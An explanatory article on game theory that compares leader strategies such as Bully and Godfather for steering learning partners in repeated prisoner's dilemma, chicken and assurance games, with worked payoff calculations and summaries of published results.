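# Leader strategies that teach learning opponents to cooperate in repeated games

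## Repeated games, learning partners and what it means to lead

A player using a leader strategy in a repeated two-player game chooses moves for their effect on what the other player will do later. This makes sense only if the other player learns, because then each move both earns a payoff now and affects that player's next choice. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, trace the study of learning in games back to at least 1951. Computer scientists took it up later, once they had learning programs that could play one another.

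### Three games

In a repeated game, the same two players play one small game round after round. In each round, they choose their moves simultaneously, see each other's move, and collect a payoff. In a payoff table, the row player picks a row, the column player picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives both payoffs, with the row player's first. In the three games that follow, each player can cooperate or defect, and the game is the same for both players.

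In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator takes 5 and leaves the partner nothing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, describe an auction with the same structure. Two bidders compete every day for the same two items, each worth $4 to either bidder. If only one of them bids on an item, it sells for $1, a profit of $3. If both bid on it, the price rises to $3 and one of them gets it at random, so each has an expected profit of 50 cents. The bidders make $3 a day each if they keep to different items, but only $1 each on average if both bid on both. A bidder who bids on both while the other keeps to one makes $3.50 on average.

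Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Swerving is cooperating. Driving on gives a driver the best result if the other swerves, but if both drive on, they collide, which is the worst result for both.

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Row defects | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, players have no temptation to defect against a cooperating partner, because they do best by cooperating too. But a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, so one who doubts that their partner will cooperate has a reason to defect.

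| Assurance | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Best responses, equilibria and guarantees

A best response is the choice that earns the most given what the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to either move, because it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. In chicken, the best response is the opposite of the partner's move, and in assurance it is the same move.

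A Nash equilibrium is a pair of behaviours in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Assurance has an equilibrium where both cooperate and another where both defect. In chicken the two equilibria in fixed moves are lopsided, with one player defecting for 3.5 and the other giving way for 1.5. (Chicken and assurance each have one more equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin every round. It pays 2.25 in chicken and 1.5 in assurance.)

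The security level is the average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. In both the prisoner's dilemma and assurance, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. In chicken, a player can guarantee 1.5 by cooperating, because that is what it earns even if the partner defects. Two cautious players in chicken would therefore both cooperate and earn 3 each, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could get 3.5 by defecting while the other cooperates.

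Payoffs in a repeated game can be combined over time by averaging or discounting. The long-run average gives no weight to any single round. Discounting multiplies a payoff *t* rounds ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as a single round's payoff.

The patience needed for cooperation depends on how the partner responds to defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner playing grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. Cooperating with this partner is worth 3, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth 5 − 4γ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through this case and finds that cooperating is optimal when γ ≥ 1/2. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it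 punishes for one round at a time and cooperation requires more patience. Alternating between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat is worth 5/(1 + γ), which is more than steady cooperation until γ reaches 2/3. At γ = 0.6, a player does best to cooperate with grim trigger (3 against 2.6) and to defect every other round against tit-for-tat (3.125 against 3).

So mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though it is not an equilibrium of a single round, and so can many other outcomes. The folk theorem, a classic result, covers every pair of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that gives each more than its security level. For each such pair, some equilibrium produces it if both players are patient enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs include 3 for each player and also, as Garrido-Merchán points out, 4.3 for one and 1.01 for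 the other. We therefore know very little about how either player fared if we know only that they reached an equilibrium. Their payoffs depend on how they got there, which depends on how they learn.

### How partners learn

Q-learning is a method from computer science in which the player keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth. After each round it shifts the estimate for the move it made a small way towards what that move brought in:

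new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate. If α = 0.1 and we ignore future rounds, a player who values defection at 2 and then earns 5 by defecting raises its estimate to 2.3. The player usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to check whether the other move is better.

A Q-learner without memory keeps only one estimate per move. Littman and Stone also use a version that remembers its own previous move and keeps separate estimates for rounds after it cooperated and rounds after it defected. This lets the learner connect its last move with how its partner treats it in the current round, so it can learn from being rewarded or punished for that move.

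Fictitious play is older and simpler. The player uses the frequencies of the partner's past moves as a forecast and plays the best response to it. Suppose a partner has cooperated in three rounds out of five. In assurance, a fictitious player expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting, so it cooperates. In chicken it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it defects. It also defects in the prisoner's dilemma, where it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, note that this is rational learning for someone convinced that the partner draws its moves from a fixed, unknown distribution (given starting beliefs of a particular form). That conviction is false when the partner is also learning.

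A gradient learner adjusts its settings in small steps, in whichever direction raises its own payoff. In the simplest case its only setting is *p*, its probability of cooperating, and the partner cooperates with probability *q*. The slope of the learner's payoff with respect to *p* is then −(1 + *q*) in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.5 − *q* in chicken and 2*q* − 1 in assurance. The prisoner's dilemma slope is always negative, so in that game the learner cooperates less and less whatever the partner does. Modern AI systems learn by the same principle, but with billions of settings. A learner is called naive if it improves its own payoff while treating the partner's behaviour as fixed, as this one does with *q*.

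Finally, some players copy whatever has worked for others, which Fudenberg and Levine describe as a form of social learning. An imitator need not be playing a best response to anything. For example, an imitator that gives way in chicken earns 1.5 and sees its partner earn 3.5. If it then copies the partner and defects, both crash and it earns only 1.

### Two followers together

All of these learners are followers, meaning that they adapt to the partner's behaviour as if their own moves had no effect on it. Following is the right approach against a partner who never changes, and Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best response in that case, but problems arise when both players follow.

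In the prisoner's dilemma, each follower learns that defection earns more whatever the other does. Both come to defect, and an occasional cooperative move then earns 0, which reinforces defection. Littman and Stone's paired Q-learners averaged between 1.16 and 1.20 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Most of the small excess over 1, the payoff for mutual defection, comes from exploration. Two players who always defect, apart from a random move one time in ten, would earn about 1.15.

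In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which start out leaning towards cooperation. They removed the name of the game from the prompt, relabelled the moves A and B, and trained pairs of agents by ordinary trial and error, each for its own reward. For several models, the average reward still fell to the level of mutual defection, as it had in earlier experiments with small neural networks.

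Learning fails differently in chicken. Suppose two of the one-setting gradient learners start with cooperation probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The first faces a partner who cooperates slightly less than half the time, so it becomes more willing to give way; the second faces the reverse and becomes less willing. The gap grows until one always cooperates and the other always defects, so a difference of two percentage points at the start decides who gets 3.5 and who gets 1.5. Chance also decided the outcome in Littman and Stone's simulations when at least one of the two Q-learners had no memory. The average payoff was between 2.39 and 2.54, near the midpoint of 1.5 and 3.5, with large swings from run to run. The exception was a pair in which both remembered their own last move. They averaged 2.87 with hardly any variation, apparently because each kept trying defection, got lower payoffs once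 the other adjusted, and went back to cooperating for a few dozen rounds. In assurance, all the pairs averaged between 1.4 and 1.9 because they sometimes settled on the good equilibrium and sometimes on the bad one.

Followers in the prisoner's dilemma also tend strongly toward mutual defection but do not always end up there. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners with no memory move in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles, but only when the payoffs make joint cooperation attractive enough. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), such learners escape long spells of defection fairly often, but the cooperation that follows is short-lived. Heavy experimentation helps them escape but also makes cooperation harder to sustain.

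Memory of both players' last moves changes more, because a learner can then represent win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which the two players made the same move and defects after any other. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can move from constant defection to Pavlov if the learning rate is small and the initial estimates are optimistic enough. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, drop the condition on initial estimates. They study two learners that explore forever and so never settle, and measure the share of time the learners spend in each pair of strategies. For some combinations of payoffs, patience and exploration, cooperative pairs take up more of the time than mutual defection does. Pavlov is more stable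 in those conditions because the gap between a learner's estimates for its two moves is wider than under constant defection, so a run of odd results is less likely to reverse their order. A boundary based on this idea sorted the simulated cases well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

Followers can cooperate, but whether they do depends on payoffs, starting estimates, memory and exploration rates. Neither player is trying to bring about cooperation.

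### Leading

A leader is a player that chooses its moves to influence what its partner does later. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a purpose-built game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up in either column, so a row player who follows will play Down. A column player who notices this answers with Left, and the row player earns 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player's best answer is Right, and the row player earns 3 and the column player 2.

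The row player has to give up some payoff to get there. If the column player uses fictitious play and has seen Down ten times in a row, it will switch to Right once Up makes up more than a third of the moves it has seen, which takes six rounds of Up. In each of those rounds the row player earns 1 when Down would have earned 2, so it is six points behind when the column player switches. It then gains a point a round and is level after six more rounds, so it comes out ahead only if at least thirteen rounds remained when it began playing Up. Giving up payoff now to change what a learning partner will expect or do later is called strategic teaching.

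Teaching also requires repeated play with the same learner. Fudenberg and Levine point out that two players in a fixed pair have good reason to try to influence each other, whereas in a large population of anonymous players who are rematched each round, a teacher will probably not meet the same opponent again for a long time. In such a population, short-sighted following is close to the best anyone can do.

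In Shoham and colleagues' game, the leader's patience benefits both players, but in Chicken it can leave the partner worse off. A player who defects every round, and whose partner adapts, gets 3.5 while the partner gets 1.5, half the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Two of the oldest leader strategies for learning programs differ in roughly this way: Bully plays whatever move earns it the most once the partner has adapted, and Godfather offers a deal that is good for both players and punishes refusal. Neither is much use against a partner who cannot learn or who is also trying to lead. When does trying to change the partner earn more than adapting to it, and for which player?

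## The case for holding firm: Bully and commitment

Bully is the simplest leader strategy. In Littman and Stone's definition, the leader finds the partner's best response to each move the leader could make, then plays the move that would earn the leader the most given those responses, repeating it every round. If the partner has two equally good responses to a move, the leader assumes the partner will choose the one that is worse for the leader. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the partner's best response is always the worst one for the leader, so Bully picks the fixed move with the best guaranteed payoff.

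Here is the rule applied to the three games from the previous section.

| | Partner's best response if the leader cooperates | Leader earns | Partner's best response if the leader defects | Leader earns | Bully's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Defect | 1.5 | Cooperate | 3.5 | Defect |
| Assurance | Cooperate | 3 | Defect | 1 | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 0 | Defect | 1 | Defect |

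In chicken, Bully drives straight every time, and a partner who adapts learns to swerve, so the leader earns 3.5 and the partner 1.5. In assurance, Bully cooperates in every round, which removes the partner's reason to doubt the leader, so both players cooperate and earn 3 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully defects and both players earn 1.

A leader that always plays the same move can influence its partner only by changing the partner's best response. In the prisoner's dilemma it can't do this, because defection is the best response to either move. In chicken and assurance, the best response depends on the leader's move, so the leader in effect chooses which of the two pure-strategy equilibria the players reach. Both players prefer the same equilibrium in assurance, but in chicken each prefers the one where the other gives way.

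A leader that holds firm usually loses points at first. If the partner uses fictitious play and has seen the leader swerve in all ten rounds of chicken, it expects another swerve and drives on. If the leader now drives on too, they crash eleven times before the partner has seen more driving than swerving and gives way. The leader earned 1 from each crash when it could have earned 1.5 by swerving, so it is 5.5 points behind. It then gains two points a round and is ahead after three more rounds. In assurance, a leader that starts cooperating with the same partner after ten rounds of mutual defection falls eleven points behind and takes six rounds to win them back.

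### Committing to a mixture

A leader can sometimes do better than Bully by choosing its move at random, as long as the partner knows the probabilities. In this game the leader picks the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader earns more from Up than from Down whatever the partner plays, and the partner's best response to Up is Left. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore Up and Left, where the leader earns 2. A leader using Bully plays Down, the partner responds with Right, and the leader earns 3.

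If the leader instead tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between Up and Down, Left and Right each earn the partner 0.5 on average. Right is therefore still a best response, and the leader averages 3.5 against it. More generally, a leader who plays Up with probability *p* averages 3 + *p* while the partner plays Right, but the partner has reason to keep playing Right only if *p* is at most one half. Compared with always playing Down, the coin toss raises the leader's average by half a point and lowers the partner's from 1 to 0.5.

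The same thing happens in the game from Shoham and colleagues in the previous section, where always playing Up earned the leader 3 and the partner 2. If the leader plays Up only a little more than a third of the time, Right is still the partner's best response, but the leader earns nearly 3.67 and the partner about 0.67, less than the 1 the partner would have earned if the leader had followed.

Economists call it a Stackelberg commitment when a leader fixes its strategy and lets its partner best-respond. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied the advantage of committing first in a two-firm market. The commitment payoff is the most the leader can earn this way, including with mixed strategies.

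The figure of 3.5 depends on a tie. The partner is indifferent between Left and Right, and the standard theory assumes that it picks the one that suits the leader. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) showed that when the partner has to estimate the odds from a limited number of observed moves, this assumption can fail. In most games that are not zero-sum, even a tiny amount of uncertainty about a mixed commitment lowers the leader's payoff below the theoretical value. In the game above, a partner who has watched 101 tosses of a fair coin has a 50% chance of having seen more Ups than Downs. If it has, it plays Left, and the leader's expected payoff in the next round is only 1.5. The leader's average over both cases is 2.5, which is less than it would get by always playing Down.

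Muthukumar and Sahai's remedy is to move the mixture slightly away from the tie. If the leader plays Up 40% of the time, a partner who has seen 101 observations is misled only about 2% of the time, and the leader averages about 3.36. They also found that a leader can gain only a little from the partner misreading its commitment.

### Reputation

Most leaders cannot bind themselves in advance, so they can only behave consistently and hope that the partner draws the right conclusion. Wolitzky (2024) introduces the problem in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course with the chain store game. An incumbent firm faces a series of possible entrants, one per round. If an entrant stays out, the incumbent earns, say, 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which costs each of them 1, or accommodate, which earns the incumbent 0 and the entrant something positive. In the last round, fighting gains the incumbent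 nothing, so it accommodates and the last entrant comes in. Because the last entrant comes in regardless, fighting in the round before is pointless too. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so every entrant enters and the incumbent never fights.

Reinhard Selten, who described the game in 1978, called this a paradox, because an entrant who had just watched the incumbent fight a hundred times in a row would surely hesitate. Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts resolved it in 1982 by supposing that entrants see a small chance that the incumbent is a tough type who always fights. An ordinary incumbent then has a reason to fight early on, because each fight makes it look tough. Entrants stay out until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds does not depend on the length of the game.

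Fudenberg and Levine proved a more general result in 1989. One long-lived player meets an endless series of partners, each of whom plays a single round after seeing all the earlier moves. The partners think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a committed type who plays Bully's move in every round. If the long-lived player is patient enough, then in every Nash equilibrium it earns nearly as much as it would by committing to that move, even though it is free to play something else.

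The proof limits the number of rounds in which a partner can fail to give way. In chicken, a new partner swerves if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to drive on. Otherwise it may not swerve, but if the leader then drives on, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that later partners assign to the committed type. A probability that starts at 1% can double only six times without passing 100%, so at most six partners can fail to swerve. With a discount factor of 0.99, a leader who crashed with the first six partners would still average about 3.35, against a commitment payoff of 3.5. If the probability started at one in a million, at most 19 partners could fail to swerve. Partners only have to expect the leader to drive on, even if they aren't convinced that it is the committed type.

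A second theorem, from 1992, covers mixed commitments and partners who see the leader's moves imperfectly. Both theorems concern the leader's payoff measured from the start of the game, and its reputation need not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that when partners see only noisy evidence of the leader's moves, the leader eventually loses its reputation. Once that reputation is secure, an occasional lapse does it little harm, so the leader keeps lapsing and gradually destroys it.

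The theorem also requires short-lived partners. A patient partner cares about what will happen after it gives the response the leader wants. In assurance, such a partner might suspect that the leader will cooperate only until the partner does, and then defect forever. No amount of cooperation by the leader can disprove this, because the partner has not yet made the move that would trigger the defection. The guarantee can therefore fail even when the leader is far more patient than the partner.

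Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that part of the result survives. A much more patient leader can still rely on any move that holds the partner to its security level, because the partner then has nothing worse to fear. Driving on in chicken is such a move, since the partner gets its security level of 1.5 by swerving, but cooperating in assurance is not. So against a patient partner, reputation better protects the commitment that exploits the partner than the one that helps it, which seems perverse. Wolitzky lists other conditions that restore the full result for a much more patient leader. One is noise in what the partner sees, which lets it learn the leader's whole strategy and not just the moves it happened to observe.

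### Leading a learner that minimises regret

Many learning programs have a mathematical guarantee about regret. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, with the leader's moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the leader does.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a leader can get as close as it likes to its commitment payoff against any no-regret learner if the game is long enough and the learner has no weakly dominated move, meaning one that some combination of its other moves always matches or beats. The leader only needs to repeat a mixture slightly to one side of the point where the learner's moves tie. In the game with the coin toss, if the leader plays Up 45% of the time, the learner loses 0.1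 on average whenever it plays Left, so a no-regret learner can play Left in only a vanishing share of rounds.

This can take a long time. Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule that raises the probability of moves in proportion to how well they have done. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a bound on its regret that comes to 2√(ln 2 / *n*) per round after *n* rounds, for two moves and payoffs between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, the bound still allows the learner to have played Left 17% of the time, and the leader might have averaged only 3.12. After a million rounds, the figures are 1.7% and 3.42.

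A leader can earn more than the commitment payoff against some learners. Multiplicative weights is a mean-based learner, meaning it rarely plays a move whose running total of payoffs is well below the best move's. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which a leader can exploit this behavior. The version below is Hartline's, with 0.1 in place of an arbitrary small number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
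|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gains only when it plays Down and the partner plays Right. If the leader plays Down more than half the time, the partner prefers Middle, and the leader loses 2 a round. If it plays Down half the time or less, its average payoff against Right is at most 0. The commitment payoff is therefore 0.

Suppose instead that the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner that always plays the move with the best running total. After the first half, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The learner has been playing Left, and the leader has earned nothing. Once the leader switches to Down, Left loses a point a round and falls to zero after 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best response to Down, but it is 450 points behind and catches up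 only at the end. The learner stays with Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader collects 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round over all 1,000 rounds. A mean-based learner shifts more gradually, but the effect is the same.

The learner has no regret at the end, because it earned 0 in total and would also have earned 0 by playing Middle or Right throughout. A stricter measure, swap regret, captures the loss. It compares what the learner earned in the rounds where it played a given move with what another move would have earned in those same rounds. In the 450 rounds where this learner played Right, Middle would have earned 450. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader cannot average more than its commitment payoff against a learner whose swap regret vanishes. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect keeps a fresh tally for the rounds in which it plays Right, so Middle looks attractive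 almost at once. A standard method converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so a designer worried about manipulation can have this protection.

For a learner with only two moves, vanishing regret implies vanishing swap regret. The cap therefore applies to any no-regret learner in the three games at the start of this section, at 3.5 in chicken, 3 in assurance and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. It is so low in the prisoner's dilemma because, whatever the leader does in a given round, a partner who cooperates earns at least 1 less than it would by defecting. A no-regret learner must end up defecting almost always, even against a leader who would reward cooperation in the following round, because regret is calculated with the leader's moves held fixed and so doesn't count such rewards.

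The cap has some weaknesses. Hartline gives a game where the commitment payoff is 0, but a learner with swap regret *r* per round may let the leader earn *r*/ε, where ε is a payoff in the table. If ε is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 is enough for the leader to earn 0.5 a round. In games with private information or several stages, learners need a stronger property than vanishing swap regret to enforce the cap. A recent candidate is low *profile* swap regret. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) reports that efficient algorithms can minimise profile swap regret, whereas minimising full swap regret in such games is intractable.

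Having several learners makes things harder for both the leader and the learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example where a leader facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than its commitment payoff. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) showed that a group of learners can be manipulated even if each has no swap regret. They designed algorithms that protect the group when all its members use them, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also showed that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can protect the group in all games.

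A leader who knows both players' payoffs can easily compute the best mixture to commit to, but computing the best way to steer a learner can be much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that even a leader who knows a mean-based learner's exact rule cannot, in general, quickly find a sequence of moves that comes within a fixed loss per round of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Earlier work had shown this for multiplicative weights. For fictitious play, it had shown only that a leader cannot always quickly find a sequence whose total payoff over the whole game comes within a fixed amount of the best. In zero-sum games, however, the leader does nearly as well as possible by best-responding to the learner's current behaviour in every round.

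A leader who doesn't know the partner's payoffs has to learn what to commit to by watching the partner respond. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) presents a game in which the number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the number of moves if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if it is mean-based. So mean-based learners, which a leader can exploit for more than its commitment payoff, can also be the hardest to learn from.

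### Committing to a whole program

Bully and the mixtures above ignore what the partner does. A leader could instead commit to a program that reacts to the partner, which changes the outcomes that are possible in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024) study a game of *T* rounds, where both players know *T*. The leader announces its program, and the partner then replies with the program that earns the partner the most.

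If the leader announces grim trigger, the partner cooperates until the last round and then defects, because the leader can no longer punish it. The partner earns 3*T* + 2 in total and the leader 3(*T* − 1). The leader can earn more by announcing that it will defect for the first half of the game and cooperate for the second, but will defect for the rest of the game if the partner ever defects. The partner's best reply is again to cooperate until the last round. Over 100 rounds, the partner earns nothing in the first 50, 3 in each of the next 49 and 5 in the last, for a total of 152. If it defected from the start, it would earn 1 a round, or 100. The leader earns 5 in each of the first 50 rounds, 3 in each of the next 49 and nothing in the last, for a total of 397. The leader therefore averages about 4 a round and the partner about 1.5.

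The leader has to exploit the partner first and cooperate afterwards. If it did the reverse, the partner would start defecting as soon as the good rounds ended, because it would have nothing left to lose. The paper's general method therefore puts the partner's worst rounds first and its best rounds last.

The leader can push this only so far, because the partner will never accept less than its security level. Collina and colleagues calculate a ceiling by finding the mix of outcomes that pays the leader most while still giving the partner its security level on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader would exploit the partner in two thirds of the rounds and cooperate with it in the rest, averaging 4.33 points per round to the partner's 1. In a game of 100 rounds, the leader can defect for 67 rounds and cooperate for 33, and the partner still earns more by complying (101 points) than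 by always defecting (100). The leader then averages 4.31. If the leader defected for 68 rounds, the partner would earn only 98 by complying, so it would defect from the start.

These outcomes are close to the lopsided pair of 4.3 and 1.01 that Garrido-Merchán uses to show how much the folk theorem allows. The folk theorem establishes only that such an outcome is possible, while a leader who commits first can pick it. For any two-player game, Collina and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find programs whose average payoff approaches the ceiling as the game gets longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner earns at least the 1 a round it would have earned without a leader, but in some other games an optimal leader leaves the partner much worse off than it would be in a single-round game.

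### What the partner must believe

The case for holding firm assumes a partner who keeps adapting and believes that the leader will not. In chicken, Littman and Stone see "an incentive to act stupid," because a player who can convince its partner that it will defect no matter what will get its way. Convincing the partner is hard because carrying out the commitment often goes against the leader's interest at the time. If the partner drives on, a leader who also drives on earns 1, while swerving would earn 1.5. A partner who thinks the leader is sensible therefore has a reason to hold out, and if the partner is also a Bully, the two crash in every round. A partner may also hold out from resentment, even though it would earn more by giving way.

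A leader can demonstrate stubbornness in chicken by crashing a few times, and a partner who counts moves can estimate the odds in a mixed strategy. The leader can't demonstrate the half-and-half program in the prisoner's dilemma this way, because its moves in the first half of the game are the same as Bully's. A partner who learns from experience sees only defection during that half and learns to defect. Even a partner who had heard the promise would have reason to doubt it, since in each later round the leader could get 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. The program works only on a partner who can inspect it beforehand and be sure that the leader can't change it. To teach cooperation to a partner who learns from experience, the leader has to reward cooperation soon after it occurs.

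## The case for an offer backed by punishment: Godfather

Godfather, Littman and Stone's other leader strategy, responds to each of the partner's moves in the very next round. The leader follows these steps:

1. Find a pair of moves, one for each player, that would give both players more than their security levels. Littman and Stone call this a targetable pair.
2. Play your half of the pair in the first round.
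3. From then on, play your half whenever the partner played its half in the previous round.
4. If the partner did anything else in the previous round, play whatever holds it to its security level for this round, then return to step 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only targetable pair. It gives each player 3, and each player's security level is 1. Defecting holds the partner to 1, so in this game Godfather is tit-for-tat, the strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the 1980s.

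Godfather also amounts to tit-for-tat in chicken and assurance. In chicken, a leader using Bully prefers the outcome where it drives on and the partner swerves. That outcome isn't a targetable pair because it gives the partner exactly its security level of 1.5, so a leader using Godfather drives on only as a punishment.

The punishment can be more complicated in other games. In Shoham and colleagues' game from the first section, the targetable pair is Up and Right, which gives the leader 3 points and the partner 2. The leader can't hold the partner to its security level with a single move, because the partner can earn 2 against Up and 1 against Down. If the leader randomizes, playing Up a third of the time and Down otherwise, the partner averages two thirds of a point whichever move it picks, which is its security level.

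Unlike Bully, Godfather makes the leader's next move depend on the partner's current one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives even a selfish partner a reason to cooperate, provided it cares enough about the next round.

### How patient the partner must be

Suppose the partner has complied so far and is considering a single refusal. It gains something this round and loses something in the next, when it goes back to complying while the leader punishes it. Next round's loss counts for γ times its face value, so complying pays if

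γ ≥ gain from refusing now ÷ loss in the next round

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner gains 2 by taking 5 instead of 3, then loses 3 by earning 0 instead of 3, so the threshold is 2/3, as in the first section. In chicken, the partner gains only 0.5 by driving on, then loses 1.5 when it has to swerve, so the threshold is 1/3.

| | Gain now from refusing | Loss next round | Discount factor needed |
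|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Daily auction | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1/5 |
| Assurance | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The daily auction is Littman and Stone's example from the first section. Refusing forever is less tempting than refusing once and then complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to deter refusing forever, as with grim trigger. In chicken, refusing forever is worth 3.5 − 2.5γ, which falls to 3, the payoff from complying, at γ = 1/5.

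If we read the discount factor as the chance of another round, 2/3 means there will be two more rounds on average after the current one. In chicken, an average of half a round more is enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma and assurance, a partner that is already being punished earns 1 a round as long as it keeps defecting. To end the punishment, it must cooperate once for 0, after which it can earn 3 a round. This is worthwhile if γ is at least 1/3. In chicken, the partner gains immediately by cooperating, because swerving earns 1.5 and crashing earns 1.

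### Teaching Q-learners

In 2001, Littman and Stone simulated both leader strategies in four games, pairing each with a Q-learner that had no memory and with one that remembered its own last move. The fourth game, deadlock, pays a player 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for defecting alone, so cooperating is the best response to either move.

Each run lasted 30,000 rounds. Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds, when learning had had time to settle, and repeated every pairing 100 times. The learners had a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, comfortably above every threshold in the table, and they chose at random in one round out of ten. These are the leader's average payoffs:

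| | Bully, learner with memory | Godfather, learner with memory | Bully, learner without memory | Godfather, learner without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Chicken | 3.37 | 2.95 | 3.38 | 2.85 |
| Assurance | 2.85 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Deadlock | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.95 | 2.81 |

Godfather with the memory learner was the only pairing that settled on mutual cooperation in all four games. The leader scored far higher with Godfather than with Bully in the prisoner's dilemma, but did better in chicken by refusing to swerve.

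We can also work out the learner's payoff from its rate of random moves. Half of those moves match its preferred move, so it departs from that move in about one round out of twenty. Against Godfather, it earns about 2.95 a round in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Against Bully, it earns about 0.95 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.48 in chicken. In chicken, a leader who plays Godfather instead of Bully therefore earns 0.42 less a round, while the learner earns nearly 1.5 more.

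The same slips explain why Godfather scores slightly less than Bully in assurance and deadlock. When the learner defects by accident in assurance, the leader earns 0 instead of 3, then punishes and earns 2 instead of 3, for a total loss of 4 points. A Bully leader loses only the first 3 points because it never retaliates. The punishment achieves nothing in either game, since a learner that has settled on cooperation has no incentive to defect.

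### Why the learner without memory is hard to teach

In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, Godfather did much worse with the learner that had no memory. Littman and Stone attribute this to the learner's inability to remember its previous move, which is the move Godfather rewards or punishes.

When a memoryless learner in the prisoner's dilemma switches from defecting to cooperating, the leader is still punishing its previous defection, so the learner earns 0 and lowers its estimate for cooperation. The leader rewards it by cooperating in the next round, but by then the learner has usually gone back to defecting. It earns 5, and the reward meant for cooperating raises its estimate for defection.

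The learner without memory sometimes learned to cooperate anyway. If it happens to cooperate several times in a row, it earns 3 each time after the first, and its estimate for cooperation rises. In the prisoner's dilemma the average was 1.38, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across runs, compared with 0.004 for the learner with memory. In assurance the average was 1.39 and the standard deviation 0.68, roughly what we would expect if one run in five ended in steady cooperation and the rest in mutual defection.

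Chicken was easier because the learner's first step away from defection immediately raises its payoff. The learner then moves in and out of cooperation, much as the two learners with memory did in the first section, but the leader still averages 2.85.

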